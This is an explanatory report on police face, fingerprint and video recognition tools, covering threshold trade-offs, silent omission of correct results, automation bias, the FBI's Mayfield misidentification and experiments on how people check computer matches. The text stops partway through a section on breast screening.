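# Automation bias and silent omission in police image-recognition tools, and the organisational safeguards against them

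## How police image-recognition tools work and how they mislead

Police image-recognition tools are programs that compare, search or sort pictures. Some compare the face of an unknown suspect with millions of custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. Others compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with stored prints, scan passers-by for wanted people, look for guns in camera feeds, or find where a certain car appears in weeks of footage. All police forces in England and Wales use face search, and there were 252,798 searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research.

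Image-recognition tools can mislead officers by suggesting the wrong person or leaving out the right one. If an officer believes a wrong match, police may arrest an innocent person, who will find out and can complain. When the tool leaves out the right person, nobody has a reason to look further, and the investigation stalls or turns to somebody else. This error is usually hard to detect afterwards because the file shows only that officers ran a search and found nothing.

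### Three forms of tool

An officer submits a picture, the probe image, and the software compares it with a reference database of pictures of known people. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar reference images, in order of likeness. British police call a face search after a crime "retrospective facial recognition", and the Home Office, the interior ministry, describes the steps in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). An investigator takes a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and sends it to a trained operator, who searches for it in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records by POST's count. The operator decides whether any of the returned images shows the suspect. If one does, the match goes to an investigating officer, who makes further checks. Police in South Wales and Gwent also use a quicker version on the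 street, in which an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and a phone app searches for the face. Fingerprint searches follow the same pattern, with a fingerprint examiner in place of the operator.

A live system runs without an officer having to start each search. Before a deployment, police load a watchlist of reference images of the people they want to find that day. A camera on a van or a lamppost films the street, and the software compares every passing face with the watchlist. When a face is similar enough to a watchlist image, nearby officers receive an alert with both pictures and decide whether to approach the person. According to the Home Office guide, the system immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but if the software fails to recognise a wanted person, that person's data is deleted too, and police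 cannot use it to discover the miss afterwards. Other live systems send alerts about objects or events, such as a handgun in a school corridor, and need no watchlist.

The last form is a filter, which selects images or footage for a person to view. Police seize phones that hold tens of thousands of photographs and collect recordings from every shop in a street, which is more than anyone has time to view. The software labels or ranks the material, and an officer searches for a red jacket or a white van and views the results. Body-worn cameras create the same surplus. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), an evaluation of AI review of police video, starts from the problem that footage outgrows the capacity to review it. The paper also notes that police hold the recordings, the software's outputs and the logs, while defendants and complainants see them only through disclosure, the legal process for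 handing material to the other side. If a filter skips a scene that would have helped a defendant, the people with the strongest motive to notice may never see the recording.

### From probe image to human decision

In a face search, the software first detects the face in the picture. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a long list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software compares the probe's template with each template in the database and calculates a similarity score for each comparison.

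The score measures likeness on the manufacturer's own scale, not the probability that two pictures show the same person, so scores cannot be compared across products. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent product scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118 but counted as a failed match. The threshold of 0.6 that POST reports for some live police systems therefore does not mean that officers act on 60% certainty.

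The match threshold is the score below which the software shows no candidates. Grother describes it as a setting that a system's owner chooses to carry out a policy. Another setting limits how many candidates the software returns, however well they score. Both settings matter in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for a search after a crime and up to six for a search on an officer's phone.

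Two rates describe how well a search performs at given settings. The true positive identification rate is how often a search for someone in the database returns the right person. It depends on the number of records (N), the number of candidates returned (R) and the threshold (T). The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold. It depends on N and T.

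Database size matters because every extra record is another chance for a stranger to resemble the probe. Suppose pictures of two different people cross the threshold once in two million comparisons. Grother gave a false match rate below one in two million for the two strong Lennon matches, so this is a demanding standard. Even so, a search of a database as large as the British one, with 16.5 million records, would return about eight records of innocent people on average. A score that would be convincing between two passport photographs is much weaker evidence when it is the highest of 16.5 million scores.

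Police can also search without a threshold, a mode that NIST calls "investigation". Grother illustrated the difference with eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. A reviewer sees all eight without a threshold, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top candidate and excludes the runner-up, whose score was 2.998.

A search in the investigation mode always returns its full quota of faces, because the software ranks the records by likeness to the probe and returns the top of the list. If the culprit has never had a custody photograph taken, the list contains the innocent people who look most like the culprit, and the search cannot show that the culprit is absent. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of the NIST tests, describes the reviewer's task in such a case as rejecting every candidate. This is harder than it may seem, because the reviewer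 judges the faces by their likeness to the probe, which is what the software used to pick them out of millions.

Low scores throughout the list can be a sign that the culprit is not on it, but an unreliable one. When NIST (2019) tested the algorithms of the time, it found that for at least 5% of images, the right person was often at the top of the list but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have since improved greatly and weak true matches have become rarer, though Grother still showed one among the hard cases of 2026.

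### The threshold trade-off

A low threshold produces more alerts, including more wrong ones, while a high threshold may "let wanted people walk past unnoticed", according to the *Police use of facial recognition* guide.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit has a picture in the database in 600 of them but not in the other 400. To keep the sums simple, assume that a search returns nothing when it misses a culprit who is in the database. With a loose threshold, the software finds 540 of the 600 culprits, but it returns only innocent people in 200 of the other 400 searches. With a strict threshold, it finds 360 culprits and returns only innocent people in 4 searches.

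| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit in database, found | 540 | 360 |
| Culprit in database, missed (blank result) | 60 | 240 |
| Culprit not in database, only innocent people returned | 200 | 4 |
| Culprit not in database, blank result | 200 | 396 |
| Non-blank results that contain only innocent people | 200 of 740 (27%) | 4 of 364 (1%) |
| Blank results that hide a culprit | 60 of 260 (23%) | 240 of 636 (38%) |

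The strict setting makes a returned face far more reliable and a blank result less so. Moving from loose to strict prevents 196 searches from returning only innocent people, but it misses 180 culprits whom the loose setting would have found. A single accuracy figure would hide almost all of this trade-off, because the loose setting gives the right outcome in 740 searches and the strict one in 756.

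The meaning of a blank result also depends on how often the culprit is in the database. With the same strict threshold and error rates, if the culprit is present in 900 of the 1,000 searches, the software misses 360 culprits and correctly returns a blank in 99 searches. The culprit is therefore in the database in 78% of the searches that return a blank. If the culprit is present in only 200 searches, the share falls to 9%. Police running real searches seldom know how often the culprit is present, because a blank looks the same whether the culprit is absent from the database or the software missed them.

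In the example, a search that misses the culprit returns nothing, but a real one can return innocent people. Half of the loose-threshold searches for absent culprits return somebody. If half of the 60 searches that missed a culprit did too, 230 of the 770 non-blank results, or 30%, would contain only innocent people. In 30 of those 230, the software would have missed the culprit and returned innocent people instead.

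The severity of the trade-off varies. The National Physical Laboratory found a band of thresholds at which the algorithm made neither kind of error on clear photographs. It also noted that probe images in casework vary in quality and that the range of scores changes with quality, so a threshold ideal for portraits may be wrong for a frame from a bus camera.

### Where a relevant result disappears

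A search, live system or filter can miss the correct result at five points, for example when its threshold is set too high.

1. The culprit or object is not in the database. A custody collection holds people whom police have already arrested, and a first offender cannot appear in a search of it. A reference picture can also be too old to be of use.

2. The image is too poor to process. The software may find no face in it at all. Grother speaks of a "capture envelope", the range of pose, light, sharpness and resolution within which face recognition works. Outside it, misses are only part of the trouble: he showed a picture of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against the wrong person. The same blur can hide the culprit and promote a stranger.

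3. The right record scores below the threshold. A turned head, sunglasses or fifteen years of ageing may be enough.

4. The list ends too soon. The right record clears the threshold, but so many strangers score higher that it falls outside the number of candidates the software returns. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with difficult photographs. For one of them only a single algorithm returned the portrait, at rank 15. For another the portrait lay outside the first 50. An operator with a list of ten would have seen neither.

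5. The software has no category for what matters. A detector built to find handguns raises no alert for a knife, and a filter that sorts footage by vehicle and clothing cannot return the moment when someone drops a key.

Developers could make some of these losses visible by having the program show when it found no usable face and how many candidates above the threshold did not fit on the list. Counting the candidates below the threshold would be pointless because they make up nearly the whole database, but the highest score among them might be worth showing. No program can show that police never photographed the culprit. Manufacturers can at most publish the categories their software detects, leaving buyers to work out which are missing.

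A silent omission occurs when the software leaves out a relevant result and gives the user no sign that anything is missing. A "no match" result is a silent omission if a culprit was there to find, because the user sees the same message when there is no culprit to find. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term in policing or psychology. Researchers who test language models have used it in a similar sense. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, counts an omission as silent when an AI assistant drops a warning the user needs and does not signal that it has left something out. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) had earlier described a page of search results on which every statement was correct but nothing could have led the searcher to notice the missing context.

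Research on language models also suggests roughly how much harder omissions are to catch than errors. For *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers added wrong entries to some lists of answers, removed right entries from others, and asked language models to repair them. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored 38% but also made many unsupported additions. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for police officers. The explanation in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, is easier to apply to them. A false statement stays on the page for a checker to examine, while an omission leaves nothing to examine. Similarly, an operator can compare a wrong face with the probe image, but not a face that never appeared on the screen.

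### Automation bias and the two human errors

A wrong face on a list does no harm until someone acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than the evidence supports, and therefore to check less. The concept comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people who flew simulated aircraft with automated aids. They described automation bias as using the computer's cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. They distinguished between commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice or act because the software gave no prompt.

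*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two terms and describes cases outside aviation. In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, made an omission error by not braking. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, although substantial evidence pointed to errors in the system. Those who relied on the accounts made commission errors for years.

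In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the most influential explanation, which is based on attention. People have limited attention and usually more than one task. When an aid is right most of the time, they shift attention from the raw evidence to work that seems to need it more. Usually nothing bad follows, so the habit strengthens. When the aid does err, the operator either does not look at the contradicting evidence or looks at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. The operators they describe are not lazy, since double-checking a dependable aid wastes effort nearly every time, and skipping the check looks sensible until the aid errs.

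If this account is right, a more reliable police tool can make its remaining errors more dangerous. With the strict threshold in the invented example, an operator would see a list of only innocent people once in 91 non-blank results, and so would get little practice in rejecting one. Features meant to help with checking may add to the problem. *From Weapons to Events* warns that anchoring an output in the recording makes it easier to check, but can also make a wrong output look as though someone has already checked it.

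Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's training, procedures and rules. They found that the US Army relied more on the machine in running its Patriot missile system, while the US Navy relied more on the human operator in running its AEGIS combat system. A police force likewise decides whether investigators receive a match as a lead to check or as an identification, and how long an operator has to review each list of candidates.

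People often misjudge photographs of strangers even when no computer is involved, so an officer who accepts a lookalike may have found the likeness convincing without any automation bias. To establish automation bias, a researcher has to show that people judge the same pair of images differently when they know what the software returned.

The idea of an omission error fits police searches less neatly than it fits cockpits. A pilot whose warning system stays quiet can still check the other instruments, and the Tesla driver could look through the windscreen. An operator who gets a blank result has no comparable check, because nobody can look through 16.5 million records to see whether the search missed one, so watching the screen more carefully would not help. The software makes the silent omission. The officer makes an omission error only by relying on the blank result, for example by concluding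 that the suspect must have no record and closing the file instead of going on to look for witnesses, phone records or DNA.

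## Fingerprint searches: the Mayfield error and the effect of list position

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. Spanish police found the man who had left the print, which does not always happen after a false match, so investigators could check each feature the FBI examiners had relied on. A later experiment with working examiners measured the opposite error, in which the right print is on the candidate list and the examiner rejects it.

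### The identification of Brandon Mayfield

The bombs of 11 March 2004 killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of the prints through Interpol to the FBI, whose automated fingerprint system, IAFIS, held the prints of more than 47 million people.

The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of the Justice Department Inspector General's 2006 review, reconstructs the search. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI Laboratory, marked seven features on the Madrid print for the computer to use and searched three databases. Each search returned up to 20 candidates with similarity scores. Mayfield's left index finger ranked fourth of 20 on the list from the criminal file, which held his prints because he was arrested as a teenager in 1985. Green concluded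 that it matched and then stopped comparing the Madrid print with the other candidates, as was normal in the laboratory.

John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, verified the identification on 19 March. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed with it. The FBI began 24-hour surveillance of Mayfield that day and soon learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. According to the Inspector General, the FBI never found anything apart from the fingerprint match that specifically linked him to the attacks.

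On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and got a negative result. Wieners flew to Madrid to defend the match, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. A court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, agreed with the FBI. About two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

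### How a lookalike became a match

Examiners compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 such points that the Madrid print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Other FBI examiners later used ten of those 15 to identify Daoud. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* therefore treats the resemblance as real. The ten points lay in similar places on both men's fingers, with consistent numbers of ridges between them. Some were endings on one finger and splits on the other, but endings and splits can be hard to tell apart in an unclear print.

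Published examples of lookalike prints had shown at most eight or nine points in agreement. Such a resemblance is rare, so a suspect whom detectives have found by other means is unlikely to be matched by chance. A chance match is much more likely in a database search, because the FBI's system held about 470 million fingerprints, compared with a single suspect's ten. As in a face search, every extra record added another chance of a lookalike.

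Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a professional certification board, told the Inspector General that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. His count fits the explanation, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct identifications that began with a search.

The resemblance doesn't explain the other five of Green's 15 points, which had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General's consultants found little or no sign of them in the Madrid print when they considered it alone. Green had also changed five of the seven features he marked for the computer. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and moved another ending by one ridge. Every change brought the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's, and four of his five original readings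 had been correct.

The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because the examiner sees a feature in the candidate's clear print and then finds it in the blurred print from the crime scene. Green said he routinely ignored his earlier markings when he compared prints. No FBI rule required him to keep a full record of his first analysis or explain why he departed from it.

The examiners also relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which matched anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although the dots were missing from most of Mayfield's recorded prints. The upper left of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's finger, but Green explained it as a separate touch. The examiners thus accepted doubtful details that supported the match and explained away a clearer discrepancy.

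It is less certain that this was automation bias. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI after the error blamed overconfidence in the computer system, but the Inspector General rejected excessive faith in the technology as a cause. Mayfield was fourth on the candidate list, which supports the Inspector General's view, since an examiner who simply deferred to the software would have chosen the top candidate. The software supplied an exceptionally good lookalike, and Green's early impression of a match then changed how he read the evidence.

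### Why verification failed

Massey knew that Green had already made an identification when he examined the prints. Several panel members thought this knowledge had "tainted" the verification, but the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to agree. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original ink prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. He declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning, so nobody can establish how he reached his conclusion.

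The Inspector General gave weight to the fact that Moses, an outsider, had made the same mistake. Moses had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague at the FBI, but he knew the FBI had identified Mayfield. He later said that once he had counted eight matching points, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that office loyalty cannot fully explain the mistake, but not whether he would have identified Mayfield without knowing the FBI's answer.

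Wieners was franker about his own part. He had reviewed Green's and Massey's results without a complete examination of his own, and he said that his respect for the two men had biased him. He also said that he had not had to settle any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The lack of disagreements may mean that examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, but the Inspector General thought it also possible that verification was catching very few errors.

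Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. Both said they lacked the time to study them properly, and one thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. By the time the Spanish result arrived in April, the laboratory knew about Mayfield's religion and his client. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if the suspect's background had been unremarkable.

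### When examiners reject the right print

The Mayfield case cannot show how a candidate's place on the list affects examiners, because nobody knows how Green would have judged the same print in another position. Dror and Wertheim tested the effect of position directly in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), and published the work in a journal in 2012 with Peter Fraser-Mackenzie and J. Walajtys as co-authors.

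The researchers gave 23 qualified examiners 160 crime-scene prints each, with a list of 10 or 20 candidates for every print, making 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons in total. The examiners received the prints among their normal casework and did not know they were in a study. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, just below it, low on the list or at the very bottom. Different examiners received the same print with the match in different places. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match.

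The examiners missed the true match in 502 of the 1,832 lists that contained it, or 27%. In somewhat more than half of these misses they said the prints came from different fingers, and in the rest they called the comparison inconclusive. The researchers chose prints of medium and low quality, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary casework. It does show that experts can miss a correct match that the software has listed.

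Position had a smaller effect than the study's reputation might suggest. Examiners missed 26% of the matches at the top of the list, 28% just below it, 31% low on the list and 26% at the bottom, differences small enough to be chance. But they spent longer on the same matching print when it was at the top. They missed more matches when they made short comparisons, and in the shortest ones they were more likely to miss a match below the top. Working quickly may have caused the errors, but the experiment only recorded the time examiners took and did not control it.

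Dror and Wertheim ran two further experiments on the same scale, with new prints.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | True matches missed | False identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position of the true match | 502 of 1,832 (27%) | 49 |
| 2 | Scores and order of the candidates | 304 of 1,224 (25%) | 31 |
| 3 | Position of the true match, order and scores | 285 of 1,832 (16%) | 22 |

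In the third experiment, position had no reliable effect on the time examiners took, and some of the results on misses contradicted the researchers' predictions. The evidence that a low position in the list causes misses therefore comes mainly from quick comparisons in the first experiment.

False identifications were much rarer and clustered in the first two places on the list. Dror and Wertheim attributed the clustering to position because some examiners chose a wrong candidate near the top while the true match was further down. There were few such cases, with only four in the first experiment's 20-candidate lists. All four disappeared when the researchers excluded lists on which an examiner had marked more than one match, probably by clicking the wrong button. This left 12 false identifications in total, or about one for every 300 lists. The rate could be higher in practice, since the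 candidates came from a database of just over 3,000 people, which contains far fewer similar prints than the FBI's database of 47 million.

Other studies find that examiners miss matches more often than they make false ones. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, cite an American study with false identifications in 0.1% of cases and false exclusions in 7.5%, and say that the Dutch national police have seen similar rates. For palm prints, the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions, and concludes that examiners set their standards to avoid wrong identifications, even though this leads to more wrong exclusions. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using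 eye-tracking data*, tracked the gaze of 121 examiners through 1,444 difficult comparisons. Missed matches were associated with shorter viewing times and fewer regions examined, which agrees with the finding on time in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment.

In a miss of this kind, the right print was on the screen and a second examiner could still find it on the same list, so the software did not silently omit it.

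### Analysing the unknown print first

Linear sequential unmasking releases information to an examiner in a fixed order. The examiner analyses the unknown print and records its features before seeing a candidate's print. Gibb and Riemen describe the version that the Dutch police have built into their fingerprint system. The examiner marks each feature green, yellow or red according to confidence and locks the analysis, and then the candidate's print appears. The examiner may still add features, but must mark them in blue to show that the candidate's print suggested them.

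Under this procedure, the five points that Green found only after seeing Mayfield's print would have stood out in blue, and his five changes would have been visible beside his original markings. A reviewer could have asked why so much of the evidence had appeared late. But the ten genuine similarities would have remained, so the procedure might not have prevented the error.

An experiment by Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, supports the order of the steps. Examiners were more likely to call an unknown print suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a candidate print than when they saw it alone, even though the candidate print came from the wrong person. This is evidence that seeing a candidate early changes judgement, but the experiment does not measure how many wrong identifications the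 procedure prevents, and Gibb and Riemen do not report error rates from before and after its adoption. The procedure also takes examiners more time, since even an easy print needs a full record.

### Blind review

The international panel recommended that verifiers not know the first examiner's conclusion. In the Dutch system, when an examiner reports a possible match, two others each analyse the unknown print and compare it with the nominated candidate. Neither can see the other's work or the details of the case. If they disagree, three more examiners can study the prints separately and then meet. If they still cannot agree, the most cautious opinion prevails.

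The full process can require eight examiners. Because the last stage is so laborious, the police first consider whether they need it. Often they do not need it, because other prints have already identified the same person. The blinding is also incomplete, because prints enter the queue for full examination only after someone has reported a possible match. An examiner who knows the system can therefore guess that a colleague favoured the candidate.

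The Dutch procedure is partly designed to catch missed matches. If the first reviewer finds no match, another examiner marks the print afresh and searches again, up to a maximum of three rounds. The second examiner may notice a candidate that the first overlooked, and the newly marked features may bring up a print that the earlier search left out. Prints that could prove less about the crime get fewer rounds.

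It is uncertain how much a fresh look can achieve. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs they had judged about seven months before. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. So a second look is more likely to raise a doubt than to turn a rejected candidate into an identification.

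### Shuffled lists and hidden scores

If examiners pay less attention to lower-ranked candidates, a police force could counter this by showing the list in random order and removing the scores. Gibb and Riemen see a particular risk with accurate software, because examiners may begin to skip the other candidates when 95% of matches are in first place. The Dutch police were considering both changes in 2023 but had not adopted them, and Gibb and Riemen called for more research.

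Shuffling the candidate list discards useful information. When the right print is usually first, an examiner who stops at a match needs only one comparison in most successful searches. If a list of 20 were shuffled, they would need between ten and eleven on average. A laboratory that compares every candidate would lose no time, but its examiners would no longer know which candidates deserved the closest attention.

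The experiments are not very reassuring. Dror and Wertheim found more misses when they rearranged the candidates in the second experiment, but not in the third. The rearranged lists in the second experiment still showed scores, and the true match had a lower score on average than in the original lists, which may have misled the examiners. None of the three experiments tested a list with hidden scores in an order that examiners knew was random.

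## Experiments on people who check a computer's answer

Reviewing the results of a face search is much like examining a list of candidate fingerprints. Psychologists have measured how often reviewers choose the right face, and how much a computer's answer changes people's judgement of whether two photographs show the same person. The effect of the software's omissions is harder to measure. The closest measurements come from hospitals and airports, where people search X-ray images for cancers and weapons that the software may not have marked.

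### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Passport offices use face searches to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff who do this work in Australia. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's previous passport photograph, taken on average six to ten years earlier. They showed the faces in random order and gave participants 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

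The 24 review staff, who check such lists among other duties, were correct on 48% of the lists. The 48 students and members of the public, who had no training, did equally well. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected frauds and sometimes for the courts, were correct on 69%. Within the two staff groups, people with more years in the job did no better than newer colleagues. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

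Half the lists did not contain the applicant, so a person who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff. The staff did poorly partly because they picked too many faces. The specialists picked fewer wrong faces. They also found the applicant more often, by 18 percentage points, because they were less likely to pick somebody else on the same list. But when the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" as often as everyone else, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a test of seven people.

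The lookalikes made the task hard. In an older experiment, people made errors on about 30% of line-ups of ten faces that researchers had put together by hand. The passport photographs were years apart, which explains some of the extra errors, but ageing cannot explain why people picked a face from a list that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues think the software found closer lookalikes among its million photographs than any researcher could find in a small collection.

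In NIST's tests, the same software placed the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. If reviewers judge only half of those lists correctly, the software and the reviewer together succeed in about 45% of searches. This estimate is rough because it combines results from police photographs and passport photographs. Targets are also much rarer in passport work than in the experiment; one estimate is that 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

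None of this measures automation bias, because nobody judged the same faces without the software's selection. People make many such errors without software. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

### "Same" and "different" labels

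A cleaner test shows people pairs of photographs with a computer's answer and varies only the answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, did this to imitate the work of border officers who supervise automatic passport gates. They ran three experiments with 30 students in each, and every student judged 210 pairs, 195 of the same person and 15 of two different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

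The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check them carefully before answering. The table gives the share of pairs the students judged correctly.

| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check labels, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
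| Check labels, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced the students even when they tried to ignore them or checked them. When the label "same" appeared beside two different people, accuracy fell to 48%, although the students knew that some labels were wrong. Accepting such a label corresponds to a commission error in a face search.

In the second experiment, students judged better when the software gave no answer (the "unresolved" column) than when it gave a wrong one. But a label showed them that there was no answer and that they had to decide for themselves, whereas users get no such notice of a silent omission.

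In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build the students' trust in the labels. They showed no wrong labels in the first two blocks of 70 pairs, and in the first block they told the students after each answer whether it was right. In the last block, which included wrong labels, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment. This fits the theory that the more reliable software is, the more dangerous its remaining errors are, but the evidence is thin. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the last block, so the figure for wrong labels is based on 30 answers. Accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was reliably lower than in the first experiment, which used different instructions, but not reliably lower than in the second, which is the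 fairer comparison.

Howard and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. They showed people 12 pairs of faces with answers from an invented algorithm that was right half the time. People's ratings of how alike the faces were moved towards the algorithm's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The algorithm's answer thus seems to affect how similar two faces look to people, as well as the final answer they give.

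### Why people do worse than a good algorithm

These experiments used labels that were wrong far more often than a good algorithm's would be, and did not measure how well the same people judged faces alone. Carragher and Hancock corrected both faults in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022), which also describes Howard's experiment. They recruited people online in the UK and analysed the answers of 608 of them across five experiments. Everyone first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, some with a simulated algorithm's answers and some, as a control, without.

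The researchers based the simulation on a real neural network. The network had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so they had to invent the simulation's errors. In the first four experiments, they assigned these errors to the pairs that had come closest to the network's threshold.

| Type of simulated software | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different" | 98% | 75% | 83% |
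| The same, with a similarity score | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Good software, accuracy stated | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Poor software, accuracy stated | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| Good software, accuracy not stated | 93% | 74% | 81% |
| Poor software, accuracy not stated | 55% | 76% | 75% |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Errors on pairs people find hard | 90% | 77% | 83% |

People did better with the help of good software in every experiment, but they never matched the accuracy of the software alone. Blind trust cannot explain this, because a person who copied every answer would have scored as well as the software. In the first experiment, people made about 14 errors in 84 pairs with the software's help. The software was wrong about two of those pairs, so people must have overruled at least 12 correct answers on average. They did this even though the researchers had told them exactly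 how accurate the software was.

Participants also accepted some of the software's errors. The last two rows come from an experiment in which Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat the software. For one group, it erred only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people judged correctly on their own, so participants could have beaten it by correcting those errors and following it elsewhere. They did not, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the software's answer was wrong. These participants had little idea when the software was wrong, yet an instruction to overrule it when it errs assumes that people can tell.

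The poor software did not make people less accurate, even when they knew only that it was right about "most" pairs. Perhaps they began to ignore it after it contradicted them on pairs they found easy. This would happen very rarely with software that is right 98% of the time.

The similarity scores matter to police because their systems produce one for every candidate. In the second experiment, participants saw a score from 0 to 1 and knew that the software answered "same" above 0.50. The software's two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct answer, so someone who rechecked only the borderline scores would have examined both. The group with scores did slightly better than the group without them, but the difference could have been chance. Trained operators might make better use of a score than these participants, who were members of the public paid £2.50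 and had nothing at stake.

Carragher and Hancock suggest that people could judge each pair before seeing the software's answer, and a formula would then combine the two judgements. Earlier studies had found that such a combination can be more accurate than either the person or the software alone. The method suits a pair of photographs better than a candidate list. A reviewer can judge each face on a list without seeing its score or rank, but the software has already selected those faces.

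### When the software gives no prompt

In the label experiments, the software always gave people either an answer or a notice that it had none. When software marks only suspicious items, a user may assume that an unmarked item has been cleared and make an omission error by overlooking something the software missed.

The early experiments by Skitka and her colleagues produced both omission and commission errors. Students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed and some without one. The experimenters told those with the aid that it was fallible and that every other instrument was completely reliable. These students still made more errors than those without the aid, including failures to respond to events that the other instruments displayed but the aid did not announce. The comparison with the unaided group shows that people missed events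 because they had the aid, and not just because the events were hard to notice.

Breast screening is closer to image recognition. Clinicians called readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. A detection program marks areas that might be cancerous so that the reader does not overlook them. Readers are not supposed to take the absence of a mark as reassurance, or to reverse a decision to recall a woman because the program found nothing.

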